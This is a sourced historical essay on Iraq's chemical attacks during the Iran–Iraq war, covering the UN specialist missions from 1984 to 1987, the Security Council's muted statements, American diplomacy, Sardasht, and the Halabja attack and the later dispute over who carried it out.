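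Rumsfeld returned to Baghdad on 26 March for six hours and saw Aziz again. Shultz had asked him to explain that the condemnation came "strictly out of our strong opposition" to chemical weapons, and that the American wish for better relations was "undiminished" (Priest (2003), in *Rumsfeld Visited Baghdad in 1984 to Reassure Iraqis, Documents Show*). This shows what Rumsfeld was told to say, but not whether he said it, since Byrne was still waiting for the records of the meeting in late 2003.

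### Four specialists in Iran

Meanwhile the Secretary-General had stopped waiting for agreement on a combined mission. He asked four specialists to travel to Iran: a Swedish chemist, a Spanish army doctor, an Australian defence scientist and the head of the Swiss defence ministry's division for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Their task was to determine, as far as possible, whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran and, if so, what type and to what extent, but it did not include identifying who had used them.

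The specialists arrived on 13 March and left on the 19th. On their first full day they visited two sites near the front. At Shatt-e-Ali, in the marshes, they examined seven damaged bombs with empty casings. At Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh, in open desert, where Iranian troops reported an attack the previous morning, they found two damaged bombs and one that had not exploded. The bombs had thin steel walls, a tube of explosive down the middle and room for about 49 kilograms of liquid. A timing fuse could set them off in the air. The specialists concluded that the bombs were meant to scatter liquid as spray and vapour, and were not conventional explosive weapons.

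Revolutionary Guard volunteers removed the damaged fuse from the leaking, unexploded bomb and drew off 40 to 50 millilitres of dark, oily liquid while the specialists watched. The specialists packed the samples themselves, tested them in Tehran and sent one each to government laboratories in Umeå, Sweden, and Spiez, Switzerland. Both laboratories identified mustard agent, which the Swedish chemists found to be more than 98 per cent pure and the Swiss just under 90 per cent.

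The Spanish doctor, Manuel Domínguez, examined 37 hospital patients and four people with milder injuries. He found blisters, inflamed eyes, darkened skin and damaged airways. Most patients also had low white blood cell counts. A 24-year-old man had a count of 300, against a normal level of about 6,000, and died the same night. The technician who defused the bombs had a burn on his forearm from a single drop. The specialists concluded that only an agent like mustard could produce this pattern.

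The evidence for tabun came later and was less complete. On 18 March, at Iran's urgent request, the specialists returned to the city of Ahvaz to see liquid from an attack the day before. An Iranian soldier had collected it from a ruptured bomb, which the specialists never saw. They asked for fragments of the bomb, but Iranian officials said there was not enough time to bring them. Both laboratories identified tabun in the liquid, at a concentration of more than 75 per cent in Umeå and about 50 per cent in Spiez.

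The patients made it much less plausible that Iran had supplied the poison itself, as a sceptic could have suspected from the sample alone. To stage their symptoms, Iran would have had to poison its own soldiers with a nerve agent. Iranian officials reported about 400 casualties, and the specialists had time to examine six. The men were trembling and sweating, most had tightly contracted pupils, and some had slow heartbeats despite large doses of the antidote atropine. One patient's level of cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerve agents block, was 470, when the normal range began at 1,900.

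On 21 March the specialists reported unanimously that aerial bombs had delivered mustard and tabun in the areas they inspected. They could not determine the extent of use in the time they had, and they did not say who was responsible. Revolutionary Guards had told them of Iraqi aircraft, but no marking on the bombs identified the air force that had dropped them. The fuses had instructions in Spanish, which at most hinted at the manufacturer. Iraq's responsibility was easy to infer, since the bombs had fallen on Iranian troops and Iraq was Iran's only enemy in the war, but the specialists' instructions did not extend to attribution.

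When the Secretary-General sent the report to the Council on 26 March, he deplored the fact that it substantiated the allegations "that chemical weapons have been used", but he did not repeat the part of Iran's allegation that named Iraq. He added that only an end to the war could fully satisfy the humanitarian concerns at stake.

### How the Council came to name nobody

Diplomats were by now dealing with the subject in two UN bodies, which later accounts sometimes confuse. Iran had submitted a draft condemning Iraq to the Human Rights Commission in Geneva. In a cable on 14 March, Shultz instructed the American delegation to seek Western support for a motion to take "no decision" on the draft, and to abstain if that failed. The National Security Archive describes Iran's draft as one for the Security Council, but the cable's heading refers to the commission. The United States said the commission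 was the wrong forum for chemical weapons. The Iran Times suggests that it just wanted to deny Iran a political victory. In the same cable, Shultz told diplomats to emphasize the American condemnation of Iraq's conduct, even as the United States tried to prevent a vote on the draft.

In New York, Britain and the Netherlands were drafting a Security Council resolution against the use of chemical weapons. Iraq's ambassador asked his American counterpart, Jeane Kirkpatrick, for "restraint", and so did the French and British representatives. Since Britain was helping to draft the resolution, it presumably wanted a mild text rather than silence. France was supplying Iraq with strike aircraft and missiles, and the Soviet Union had resumed its own arms deliveries in 1982. Three permanent members other than Britain, each with a veto, thus had reasons of their own to keep the wording soft.

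On 29 March Nizar Hamdoon, whom Iraq had sent to Washington the previous November to head its diplomatic office (Middle East Quarterly), called on Deputy Assistant Secretary of State James Placke. Iraq, he said, strongly preferred a presidential statement, which the Council's president reads out for its members without a vote, to a resolution. He had three wishes for the text:

- a reference to the Council's earlier resolutions on the war
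- a reference to progress towards ending the war
- no identification of any country as the user of chemical weapons

Placke answered that the United States could accept these points if the Council did. He also told Hamdoon that the new export controls covered five chemicals, and asked Iraq to stop trying to buy them. According to the department's record, he explained, "We do not want this issue to dominate our bilateral relationship."

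The Council met the next day at 12.45 and adjourned ten minutes later. Its president, Javier Arias Stella of Peru, was the only speaker recorded in the UN Security Council's *2524th Meeting* (1984). Speaking for the members, he strongly condemned "the use of chemical weapons reported by the mission of specialists", reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol and called on "the States concerned" to respect it. He recalled the earlier resolutions, urged a ceasefire and asked the Secretary-General to continue mediating. He did not name Iraq as the user. A State Department official who circulated the text said that it "contains all three elements Hamdoon wanted".

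Despite that remark, there is no evidence that American diplomats removed Iraq's name as a favour to Hamdoon. The statement used the text of the Dutch draft, which already omitted the name, according to a State Department paper of 29 March in the Reagan Library's *NSPG 0087 03/30/1984* (1984). The department intended to support that draft if it came to a vote. The documents don't show who turned the resolution into a statement, but they show that Washington knew what Iraq wanted, was ready to accept it, and noticed afterwards that Iraq had got it.

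The call for a ceasefire also helped Iraq, which had wanted one since 1982. Iran had brought the Council proof that its soldiers were being gassed. The Council's members condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming the country responsible, and again asked Iran to stop fighting.

When reporters asked that day whether Iraq's use of gas would affect American efforts to expand trade and restore relations, the State Department's spokesman answered, "No. I'm not aware of any change in our position." On 5 April Reagan signed another directive, ordering a plan "to avert an Iraqi collapse" and an "unambiguous" condemnation of chemical warfare, with "equal stress" on dissuading Iran from its "ruthless and inhumane tactics". The United States and Iraq restored relations on 26 November. Shultz told Aziz that the United States would continue to oppose the use and production of chemical weapons,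 and that this position was "not directed specifically at Iraq".

### Could pressure have worked?

American officials warned Baghdad in November, December and February before condemning it in public. The documents on the diplomacy of these months don't show that the United States approved Iraq's gas attacks, although popular histories have often accused it of approving and abetting them, as *An Agonizing Death* points out. It is harder to tell whether American officials could have stopped the attacks.

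The best evidence that protests could restrain Iraq is a State Department briefing paper of 16 November 1984. Officials in the department's politico-military bureau believed that Iraq had stopped using chemical weapons in response to the American protest of November 1983, and had resumed in February 1984. If they were right, even a polite protest had halted Iraq's use of the weapons for about three months.

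But the timing has another explanation. Iraq was using gas mainly to break Iranian offensives, and Iran launched no big offensive between the autumn of 1983 and 16 February 1984, so a pause would be expected even if Iraq had ignored the protest. The bureau that credited the protest with the pause had also proposed the protest, and was writing a year later. Its officials had predicted in November 1983 that Iraq might use gas again "particularly if Iran threatens to break through Iraqi lines". At most, the paper shows that the protest may have restrained Iraq while it had little need for gas.

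It is also unclear whether gas attacks declined in the months after the Council's statement. Robinson and Goldblat found in May 1984 that reports of gas had become less frequent but had not stopped, and a British television crew came across evidence of a mustard attack in mid-April. Iranian media had also stopped publicising the attacks, so the attacks themselves may not have become less frequent.

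In the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*, the historian Michael Brill writes, contrary to the bureau, that the United States had "limited to no ability" to influence Iraq's use of gas. He bases his broader argument on captured Iraqi records, which show that Saddam deeply distrusted Washington even while it was helping him. The State Department was almost as doubtful in March 1984. It suggested that its leverage might depend partly on strengthening Iraq's other forces, so that Iraq would feel less need for gas, but it knew of nothing it could supply that would make "a significant or immediate difference".

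Brill is probably right about protests. There is much less evidence about the effect of withholding things Iraq wanted, because Washington never tried it. The condemnation of 5 March hurt relations for a few weeks, during which American officials mostly reassured Iraq that nothing else would change. They could have held back export credits, the pipeline project or the restoration of relations, but nobody threatened to do so, and Iraqi records therefore can't show how Saddam would have responded.

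Washington did attach such a condition to another issue in the same months. In December 1983 Eagleburger urged the Export-Import Bank to finance sales to Iraq, arguing that Saddam had met American requests on terrorism and expelled the Palestinian militant Abu Nidal. This is a weaker case of successful leverage than it first appears, because the department's March briefing for Rumsfeld still referred to Iraq's "support and sanctuary" for Abu Nidal's group. Giving up a militant, even sincerely, was also a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon that Iraq's leaders thought was holding the front.

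Iraq did care about its reputation, as shown by Kittani's complaint about the manner of the condemnation and Hamdoon's request that the Council name no country. A resolution naming Iraq would at least have damaged that reputation, though embarrassment alone probably would not have outweighed the fear of losing the war.

Financial pressure might have mattered more. In October 1983 the State Department estimated that aid from Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states had fallen to less than half its earlier rate of about $1 billion a month, and that Iraq had nearly exhausted its reserves. Iraq would have struggled to ignore a joint threat from its creditors and arms suppliers. But those governments feared an Iranian victory, and in its paper for the White House meeting of 30 March the State Department considered ways to strengthen Iraq, not a threat to withdraw support.

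## Confirmed use without penalty, 1985–1987

When the members of the Security Council condemned the use of gas in March 1984, they could justify not naming Iraq because the UN specialists had not named it either. The specialists did name Iraq in 1986 and again in 1987, and the Council's members repeated the finding in their own statements but imposed no penalty. In the same years Iraq extended its gas attacks from soldiers to a town.

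On 29 June 1984 Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar asked Iran and Iraq to promise to observe the Geneva Protocol, and Iran agreed. In May 1987 Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, complained that Iraq had still not answered, according to *A Chronology of Events Relating to Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie 2007), a working draft that draws on UN letters and press reports.

### Evidence from European hospitals

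Iraq used mustard and tabun again in March 1985, when Iran attacked in the marshes north of Basra. Iran flew some of the wounded to Europe, and the Secretary-General sent Manuel Domínguez, the Spanish army doctor from the 1984 team, to examine them. In early April he saw 17 patients in London, Ghent and Recklinghausen, West Germany. His report appears in Pérez de Cuéllar's *Letter dated 17 April 1985 from the Secretary-General* (1985).

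Fifteen of the 17 had the blackened, peeling skin and damaged eyes and airways that Domínguez knew from the year before. One man's urine contained mustard, and some patients remembered a smell of garlic. The three patients in Ghent also had raised cyanide in their blood, so Domínguez thought the attackers might have used hydrogen cyanide as well, though he found it hard to see how one bomb could carry both. Tabun may be a better explanation, because a tabun bomb can give off hydrogen cyanide when it explodes, and the CIA believed that Iraq had used tabun in this offensive.

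Domínguez concluded that Iranian soldiers had been victims of mustard gas attacks in March 1985, but he did not say who was responsible. He saw no bombs or craters, and his only evidence that aircraft had dropped the gas was the patients' accounts.

On 25 April the Council met for about ten minutes to hear its president read another statement. According to the UN Security Council's *2576th Meeting* (1985), its members were "appalled that chemical weapons have been used against Iranian soldiers". They did not name the attacker, and they urged "both parties" to observe humanitarian law. In its *Letter dated 25 April 1985* (1985), the Permanent Mission of Iran to the UN had written that the world was looking to the Council "to condemn the aggressor". Three days later Iraq's ambassador responded to the Council's statement by saying that his country would "use all means available to it" if Iran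 attacked again.

In a joint estimate of August 1985, American intelligence agencies described a "subdued international response" to the use of gas in several recent wars. They expected other countries to conclude that they could use it without unacceptable censure or sanctions. The agencies thought Iraq's leaders minded the bad publicity but saw it as part of a larger propaganda campaign against Iraq, and had decided to deny using gas.

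### The battles of February and March 1986

On 9 February 1986 Iranian troops crossed the Shatt al-Arab, the river that forms the southern end of the border, and then captured the al-Faw peninsula, next to Kuwait. Iran opened a second offensive in the north later that month. Iraq answered both with more gas than it had used in earlier years. The CIA estimated that Iraq used at least 100 tonnes of chemical agent and caused about 8,000 casualties.

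Iranian medical authorities gave higher numbers, reporting that hospitals in Ahvaz had treated nearly 2,000 gas patients and one infirmary in Tehran nearly 10,000. The two totals probably overlap, because Iran was flying patients from Ahvaz to Tehran. The totals may also include people with slight injuries.

Gas neither stopped the Iranian advance nor made Iraq's counter-attacks succeed. Even on the CIA's lowest figure, Iraq used about 12 kilograms of agent for each casualty. Part of the problem was that Saddam Hussein had personally dictated tactics, which made pilots anxious not to lose an aircraft, and they often dropped too little agent in one place to have a military effect. The Iranians also expected gas by now. They had masks, decontaminated the ground, and moved casualties out by ambulance and helicopter. In one evacuation in March, the helicopter pilots wore masks but no protective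 suits, and nobody cleaned the helicopters, yet none of the crew reportedly fell ill. The CIA took this to mean that contamination had been light or that the agent had evaporated quickly.

Iraq could replace what it wasted. By the autumn the CIA thought Iraq was making at least six tons of mustard a day, enough to replace 100 tonnes in under three weeks. The total that Iraq later declared suggests its factories rarely, if ever, ran at that rate.

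### Iraq is named

Iran asked for a UN investigation on 12 February and hinted that it might retaliate in kind if the United Nations could not stop Iraq. Two days later several Council members urged the Secretary-General to send a team as soon as possible. According to the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1986), he preferred to wait until the Council had finished its formal debate on the war. The debate took another ten days, during which heavy rain and floods washed over the sites.

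The debate ended on 24 February with resolution 582. The Council deplored the use of chemical weapons in breach of the Geneva Protocol but did not say who had used them. This was the first time it had mentioned chemical weapons in a resolution on the war. It also called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal to the international borders. Iran welcomed the resolution as a step towards condemning Iraq as the aggressor, but complained that the Council should have condemned Iraq by name for using gas.

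Three of the four specialists from 1984 reached Iran on 26 February. The fourth stayed behind for family reasons but helped assess the evidence afterwards. Their instructions now covered the circumstances in which gas had been used as well as its type and extent, so they had more room to discuss responsibility. They also had a portable British detector set to register mustard and nerve-agent vapour.

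On 28 February the detector picked up mustard gas at three sites around the city of Abadan. Iran said two of the sites had been attacked about two weeks earlier, and their craters still gave off traces. The team heard that aircraft had bombed the third site, a field hospital, the previous morning. One bomb had burst 15 metres from the hospital entrance. At another crater, about 50 metres from the entrance, the reading exceeded the detector's scale. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland both found mustard in the soil.

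The specialists could not tell from the craters whose aircraft had dropped the bombs, but this time they were able to interview nine wounded Iraqi soldiers from the al-Faw front, who were in Tehran. Nearly all said that Iraqi aircraft had gassed them, either after they had surrendered or been captured, or while they were caught between the lines. They had recognised the aircraft as Iraqi because the planes were bombing Iranian positions and Iranian guns were firing at the planes.

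In Ahvaz the team questioned an Iraqi pilot the Iranians had shot down several days before. He said he had flown two "special missions" with chemical bombs. Such missions needed special authorisation, and pilots were not allowed to inspect the bombs closely. His description of their colour, shape, markings and weight nevertheless matched the bombs the specialists had examined in 1984.

All ten men were prisoners, and Iran had also handled the 1984 bombs, so it could in principle have coached the pilot. The specialists recorded that the men spoke freely. The pilot also said that Iraq had replaced its time fuses with impact fuses, which would help explain why the team found no unexploded bombs this time. The testimony, soil, bomb fragments and hundreds of patients together were strong evidence, and the specialists concluded unanimously that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons. On 12 March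 the Secretary-General reported that finding to the Council in his own name.

The evidence for nerve agents was weaker. Iranian doctors reported many cases, including nearly 1,000 at one infirmary, but the specialists found no sign of tabun comparable to what was found in 1984. *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists* reports their overall conclusion that Iraq used mainly mustard, and nerve gas on some occasions. The CIA later wrote that the UN team had confirmed tabun in these battles and found mustard of 95 per cent purity. The CIA may have confused this mission with the 1984 one, because the 1986 soil samples contained at most 0.2 per cent mustard.

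Iraq declined the Secretary-General's offer to send the team to Iraq as well to investigate its allegations against Iran. It argued that the Security Council had already addressed chemical weapons in resolution 582, and that "secondary" aspects should not be handled separately from a general settlement.

The Council's members responded on 21 March with a statement, printed in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1986). They noted with concern that "chemical weapons on many occasions have been used by Iraqi forces" and strongly condemned this "clear violation" of the Protocol. The same statement also condemned "the prolongation of the conflict", a criticism that applied mainly to Iran, and noted that Iraq was willing to stop fighting at once.

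Iraq's foreign minister still objected that the text lacked "the required degree of balance". His complaint suggests that being named harmed Iraq in some way, but Iraq lost none of the arms, loans or trade that the Council could have put at risk.

### Did the United States vote against the statement?

UN records do not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that the United States cast the only vote against the Security Council's presidential statement of 21 March 1986. The published text records no vote, and Council members do not vote on presidential statements. The president could speak "on behalf of the members of the Security Council" only if they all agreed, so a firm American objection would have blocked the statement.

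The Permanent Mission of Iran to the UN's *Letter dated 30 July 2002* (2002) is sometimes cited as the source for the story of a lone American vote. It quotes the statement but mentions no such vote. The mission accused the Council of "political expediency" over gas attacks in 1988, so it would have had every reason to mention the vote if there had been one. American diplomats may have argued for milder wording in private consultations, but that is a separate claim that would need its own evidence.

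### The mission of 1987

In April 1987 Iran reported large gas attacks on five consecutive days around Abadan and Khorramshahr that injured at least 100 civilians. It asked for a new investigation and a mandatory embargo on the chemicals and technology Iraq needed to make its weapons. Iraq, which had just accused Iran of using gas, let the UN specialists into the country for the first time. Iran then proposed that they inspect Iraq's chemical factories while they were there, and offered to supply the locations.

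The specialists saw fewer and milder injuries in Iran than in 1986, but many of the injured were now civilians. In a Tehran hospital they met a pregnant peasant woman and her two daughters, aged two and four, all with mustard injuries. The older girl died less than two hours later. In their report of 6 May, they found that Iraqi forces had repeatedly used mustard against Iranian forces, and probably nerve agents on some occasions. They also found Iraqi soldiers with gas injuries but could not establish the source.

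The UN team may have left evidence of attacks on Iraqi Kurds out of its report. From mid-April, Iranian and Kurdish sources reported that Iraq was gassing Kurdish villages in the north of the country. In May, Kurdish rebel officials reported 33 deaths in at least two dozen villages, while a much later account puts the death toll in just two villages at 750. Guthrie notes a rumour that the UN team met some of the injured Kurds, considered them outside its remit, and passed the information to the Secretary-General's office by other means.

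The specialists told the Secretary-General that another visit would not help much. They wrote that "technically there is little more that we can do" to help the UN prevent the use of chemical weapons in this war. They had established that Iraq was using these weapons and identified which ones. It was now up to governments to act on the finding.

On 14 May, the Council's members said they were "deeply dismayed" that Iraqi forces had repeatedly used gas and that civilians had been injured, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1987). They again condemned an "open violation" of the Protocol and the prolongation of the war. The wording had become more exact each year, but the members still only told Iraq and Iran to respect the Protocol and asked no other government to act on Iraq's violations. Iran's foreign ministry regretted that the statement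 lacked "executive teeth". Iraq complained that the Council had mentioned injured Iraqi soldiers without blaming Iran.

### Sardasht

On 28 June 1987, just over six weeks after that statement, Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas bombs on Sardasht, a mainly Kurdish town of about 12,000 people in north-western Iran.

Iran first reported 10 dead and 650 injured. Within days it reported 12 dead and 2,000 casualties, and by the end of July, 60 dead. Within a year it put casualties at 8,129. *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024) gives the figures that most later accounts use, 130 killed and 8,000 injured. Mustard gas often kills slowly, which explains much of the rise in deaths. It explains less of the rise in casualties from 2,000 to 8,000. The later figure probably includes people who had been exposed but did not need hospital treatment at first.

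All these numbers come from Iran. The attack itself is not in serious doubt, because foreign journalists visited soon afterwards and Iran sent patients to hospitals in Brussels, Madrid, Rome and Vienna.

Asadzade calls the attack on Sardasht the first chemical attack in history aimed at a purely civilian population. That is hard to reconcile with the reports from Kurdish villages two months earlier. Velayati made a narrower claim to the disarmament conference in Geneva in July. He said that Iraq had gassed residential areas before, but that this was the first time it had poisoned an entire city.

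Iran asked the UN to send investigators immediately. None seem to have gone, since Iran's own later list of UN missions includes none between April 1987 and the spring of 1988. The specialists' advice that they could add little may have made Iran's request easier to refuse. But their previous missions had dealt mostly with attacks at the front, and an official finding on the bombing of a town would have been new.

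Three weeks after the bombing, on 20 July, the Council adopted resolution 598, its strongest text on the war. The resolution demanded a ceasefire under the part of the UN Charter that allows binding measures. It again deplored the use of chemical weapons contrary to the Protocol, in nearly the same words as resolution 582 in 1986, and again did not say who had used them. This passage was now in the preamble, whereas resolution 582 had included it in the numbered paragraphs. Asadzade points out that the Council named Iraq as the user only in statements, which carry less legal weight than resolutions.

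### What Iraq's suppliers gave and said

The Soviet Union, Iraq's largest arms supplier, sold it tanks, combat aircraft and Scud missiles in these years. Iraqi engineers later extended the Scuds' range far enough to reach Tehran. France, the second-largest supplier, sold Iraq Mirage fighters and Exocet anti-ship missiles, much of it on credit. China sold weapons to both sides. All three countries were permanent members of the Council and agreed to the statements that named Iraq. None is known to have made its deliveries conditional on Iraq ending the gas attacks.

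Britain refused to sell lethal weapons to Iran or Iraq, but it continued to support other exports to Iraq with government-backed credit. West Germany contributed mainly through private companies. By April 1985, West German doctors were treating Iranians for mustard gas burns.

On 25 May 1987, Britain, France, West Germany and the other members of the European Community cited the finding that Iraqi forces had again used gas, strongly condemned "these flagrant breaches" of the Protocol, and appealed for an immediate end to them. They promised to keep developing their "internal arrangements" for upholding the Protocol but announced no measure against Iraq.

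Saudi Arabia and Kuwait lent Iraq tens of billions of dollars during the war and sold oil on its behalf. Arab governments said less about gas than the Europeans did. In April 1987, a year after the Council first named Iraq, Arab League ministers passed a resolution on the war that cited resolution 582 but did not directly mention chemical weapons.

### Why nobody imposed a penalty

Many governments feared an Iranian victory more than they objected to chemical weapons. After Iran captured al-Faw, its troops stood within sight of Kuwait, and the Council's members worried in their 1986 and 1987 statements that the war would spread to other countries. Asadzade argues that the response was weak mainly because Iraq was valuable as a counterweight to revolutionary Iran.

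This fear explains the lack of penalties better than it explains the Council's choice of words. The members did not name Iraq in April 1985 but did in March 1986, when Iraq was in greater danger. They may have felt able to do so because naming Iraq did not weaken its army.

Fear of an Iranian victory also does not rule out every penalty. In April 1987 Iran asked for an embargo on chemicals and chemical technology, which would have left Iraq with its tanks, aircraft and loans. If the CIA was right that gas was unlikely to be a major factor in the war's outcome, such an embargo would not have given Iran victory. Other governments may have thought gas mattered more, as Iraq's leaders certainly did. The CIA also thought Iraq was by then fairly immune to trade restrictions, so an embargo might have been mostly symbolic. It would still have been a formal penalty, but the Council did not impose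 it.

Iran had also made itself hard to help by rejecting ceasefires since 1982, staying away from Council debates and fighting on Iraqi soil. Diplomats could argue that the surest way to stop the gas was to stop the war. Pérez de Cuéllar partly agreed, repeating in 1986 that only an end to the conflict could meet the humanitarian concerns, but he added that he had a duty to limit the suffering in the meantime. Iraq used the same argument to avoid discussing its use of gas at all. But the Protocol is a rule for wartime. If Iran had to accept a ceasefire before anyone would enforce the ban, the ban gave its soldiers no protection while they were fighting.

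Trade gave some governments a further reason to keep quiet. In 1985 the American agencies wrote that slow growth at home was pushing European countries to seek export markets, and that most countries would be reluctant to keep their firms out of the growing trade in chemical-warfare equipment. They also said that West European governments had "their own reasons" for keeping chemical weapons out of public view. Censors removed the next passage, so the document does not establish that trade was one of those reasons. Lenders and arms dealers had an obvious interest in Iraq's survival, since a defeated Iraq might never have paid its debts. But some of the same countries also sold to Iran, so commercial interest alone would not have made them favour Iraq.

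According to the same estimate, many American allies also doubted that public accusations achieved anything and preferred to stay silent or work through diplomatic channels. The agencies were thinking mainly of accusations against the Soviet Union and its allies, whose reprisals governments also feared. Iraq could do much less to harm these American allies, so this reluctance probably mattered less in its case.

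Diplomats also habitually addressed both sides equally, because a mediator needs access to both governments and neutral wording is easier for fifteen Council members to agree on. Resolution 598 followed this habit despite clear evidence against Iraq, though the statements of 1986 and 1987 show that the members could break it when they wanted to.

Treating both sides equally could also do harm when only one was being gassed on a large scale. In April 1987 a British defence official drafted export guidelines that barred the supply of anything that might help Iran or Iraq to wage chemical warfare. According to the draft, current policy was to prevent the sale of *defensive* equipment to either country, and officials were to watch for buyers elsewhere who might pass it on. There was a case for denying masks and suits to Iraq, because troops who use gas need protection from it, but the same policy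 also denied them to the Iranians, who were the main victims.

### "So small"

In November 1986, the CIA predicted that Iraq would continue its chemical attacks. Its analysts judged that gas had become less effective in battle since 1983, and they expected Iraq's skill to improve only slightly with practice. But gas still caused large numbers of casualties, production was growing, and they expected Iraq to use more agent in each attack. They also worried that as more countries in the Middle East and elsewhere acquired chemical weapons, using them might come to seem politically acceptable.

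By the time of the CIA's assessment, UN specialists had confirmed three times that gas was in use, and in 1986 they had named Iraq as the user. The Security Council's members had also condemned Iraq by name. The CIA still doubted that Iraq would give up chemical weapons in the foreseeable future, because "the political costs of continued CW use have been so small." The released text quotes no Iraqi official on how Baghdad weighed foreign reactions, so the analysts seem to have judged mainly from what Iraq had done and what had happened to it afterwards.

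## Halabja and the dispute over who gassed it, March–May 1988

In mid-March 1988 Iran and its Kurdish allies captured Halabja, a town in north-eastern Iraq. On 16 March Iraqi aircraft gassed the town and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians. A week later American officials suggested that Iran had used gas there too. The Security Council did not respond until May, when it called on both sides to refrain from using chemical weapons.

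### The attack

Iranian Revolutionary Guards and Kurdish peshmerga guerrillas entered the Halabja district on 13 or 14 March and routed the Iraqi army. Many Iraqi soldiers drowned in a nearby lake and thousands became prisoners, according to Hiltermann's *Halabja* (2008). By 15 March the peshmerga controlled the town, and the Iranians had taken the Iraqi defences on the hills around it.

Residents were glad to see the Iraqi army go, but they expected reprisals. Iraq had ordered its public employees to leave on the 15th. They also remembered May 1987, when security forces razed a neighbourhood of Halabja after street protests. Human Rights Watch's *Genocide in Iraq* (1993) quotes a message about that operation, in which the town's security director passed on an order to execute wounded civilians once officials had confirmed their hostility to the authorities.

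On the morning of the 16th, Iraqi forces shelled the town and bombed it from the air, partly with incendiaries, and many people sheltered in cellars. According to a reconstruction on The Trench, the blog of the chemical weapons researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, the gas attack began in the northern part of town in mid-afternoon and may have continued into the evening. Chemical attacks elsewhere in the district continued until the 18th.

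The gas was heavier than air and sank into cellars. *The Lessons of Halabja* (2003), an editorial by the US government's broadcaster, VOA, describes the morning bombardment as a deliberate way to drive people underground before the gas attack. The sequence of attacks fits that account, but the editorial came out weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, and no Iraqi order describing such a plan has surfaced.

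Médecins sans Frontières, the first foreign medical organisation to reach Halabja, arrived on 24 March. Its team had the impression that people had died suddenly while driving, eating or fetching water. Many others died in their cellars, and still more on the roads out of town, according to Cockburn's *What happened in Halabja*. On a visit in 2005, Cockburn learned that the grassy mounds beside the road were graves. The Revolutionary Guards and peshmerga had protective equipment and lost few people.

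Iraq used mustard gas and at least one nerve agent, probably sarin. Hiltermann attributes most of the deaths to the nerve agent and most of the injuries to mustard gas, which fits how the two work.

### How many died

Nobody made an accurate count of the bodies. Survivors, peshmerga and Iranian soldiers buried the dead quickly in mass graves, and the Iraqi army later retook the town. The published figures come from different methods:

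| Deaths | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| At least 3,200 | Names of the dead collected by Shorsh Resool, a Kurdish researcher |
| About 5,000 | The figure in most later accounts, which Iran was already giving in April 1988 |
| More than 5,500 | Iran's statement to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 22 March, which also gave 12,500 total casualties |
| About 6,800 | Local organisations that provided relief to survivors |

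Resool's figure is the best documented, but it is a minimum. A list of names will miss families with no survivors to report them, and perhaps people Iraq had moved into the district's resettlement camps after destroying their villages. Iran's figures may be too high, because Iran wanted to draw attention to the attack and announced them within days. The true death toll is probably between 3,200 and somewhat over 5,000.

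### The Anfal campaign

Halabja was the deadliest gas attack in a larger war against Iraq's Kurds. In March 1987 Saddam Hussein gave his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid extraordinary powers over the Kurdish north, where the main rebel parties had Iranian support. That June al-Majid declared more than 1,000 villages prohibited. He ordered commanders to bombard them at random "to kill the largest number of persons present", and to execute captives aged 15 to 70 after interrogation.

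Anfal, Arabic for "spoils of war", was the army's code name for the campaign that followed in 1988. Troops cleared the countryside one area at a time, took villagers to transit camps, separated them by age and sex, and sent tens of thousands to execution sites in the desert. Human Rights Watch estimates that the troops killed 50,000 to 100,000 people between February and September, most of them non-combatants. Its researchers interviewed more than 350 witnesses and examined part of a 14-ton collection of captured government records. In 1991, when Kurdish leaders put the number of missing at 182,000, al-Majid replied that it "could not have been more than 100,000".

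Firing squads killed most of the Anfal victims. The army used gas mainly to break up rebel bases and to drive villagers from their homes so that waiting troops could capture them. Human Rights Watch documented 40 chemical attacks on Kurdish targets, including at least 60 villages besides Halabja, from April 1987 to August 1988.

Hiltermann, who did much of the fieldwork for the Human Rights Watch study, argues that Halabja set the pattern for Anfal. After word of the attack spread through the Kurdish region, a small amount of gas on the first day of an operation was enough to make people flee. He adds that the insurgency collapsed overnight and that Iraq had announced the fall of a main rebel headquarters by 19 March. The collapse may have been less sudden, since Human Rights Watch treats the attacks on the valley around that headquarters as the first stage of a campaign whose killings began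 in February.

It is less clear who ordered the attack on Halabja. Palkki and Lawrence Rubin, in *Saddam Hussein’s role in the gassing of Halabja*, report no direct proof that Saddam explicitly ordered it, but conclude that he had made gassing Kurds permissible and even desirable. After his capture in 2003, Saddam reportedly told an FBI interrogator that the decision had been his, but told a CIA officer that he had given no such order. Tariq Aziz said that Saddam withdrew his commanders' permission to use gas in response to the attack. Both men had reason to protect themselves, and Alvira (2022), in *Saddam Hussein’s gassing of the Kurds*, points out that Saddam punished none of the officers involved and later decorated those who had carried out Anfal. An Iraqi court later convicted al-Majid. The uncertainty about Saddam's order concerns responsibility within the Iraqi government and is not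 evidence that Iran was involved.

### Washington accuses Iran

Iran flew foreign reporters to Halabja within days, and their pictures of the dead appeared on television around the world. On 23 March, State Department spokesman Charles Redman said Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons. He added that there were "indications that Iran may also have used chemical artillery shells in this fighting", but gave no details. Anonymous officials cited intercepted battlefield communications and other secret sources.

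On the same day, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, circulated a short update on the war. The DIA attributed most of the casualties in Halabja to cyanogen chloride, a cyanide gas from the First World War, and the mustard casualties to Iraq. It said Iraq had never used cyanogen chloride, while Iran "has shown interest in it". Its case against Iran therefore depended on an early report about the agent and an assumption about which country possessed it. The text quoted on The Trench mentions no intercept, Iranian shell or witness to an Iranian attack.

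The story became more detailed as others repeated it. In September 1988 Senator John McCain put a paper by the military analyst Anthony Cordesman into the *Congressional Record*. According to the paper, Iraqi aircraft first bombed the town with mustard, and the Iranians then mistook the fleeing Kurds for Iraqi troops and fired hydrogen cyanide at them. The paper also misdated the attack to 26 February. A consultant's 1992 study copied both the story and the date, and some later analysts treated that study as an original source.

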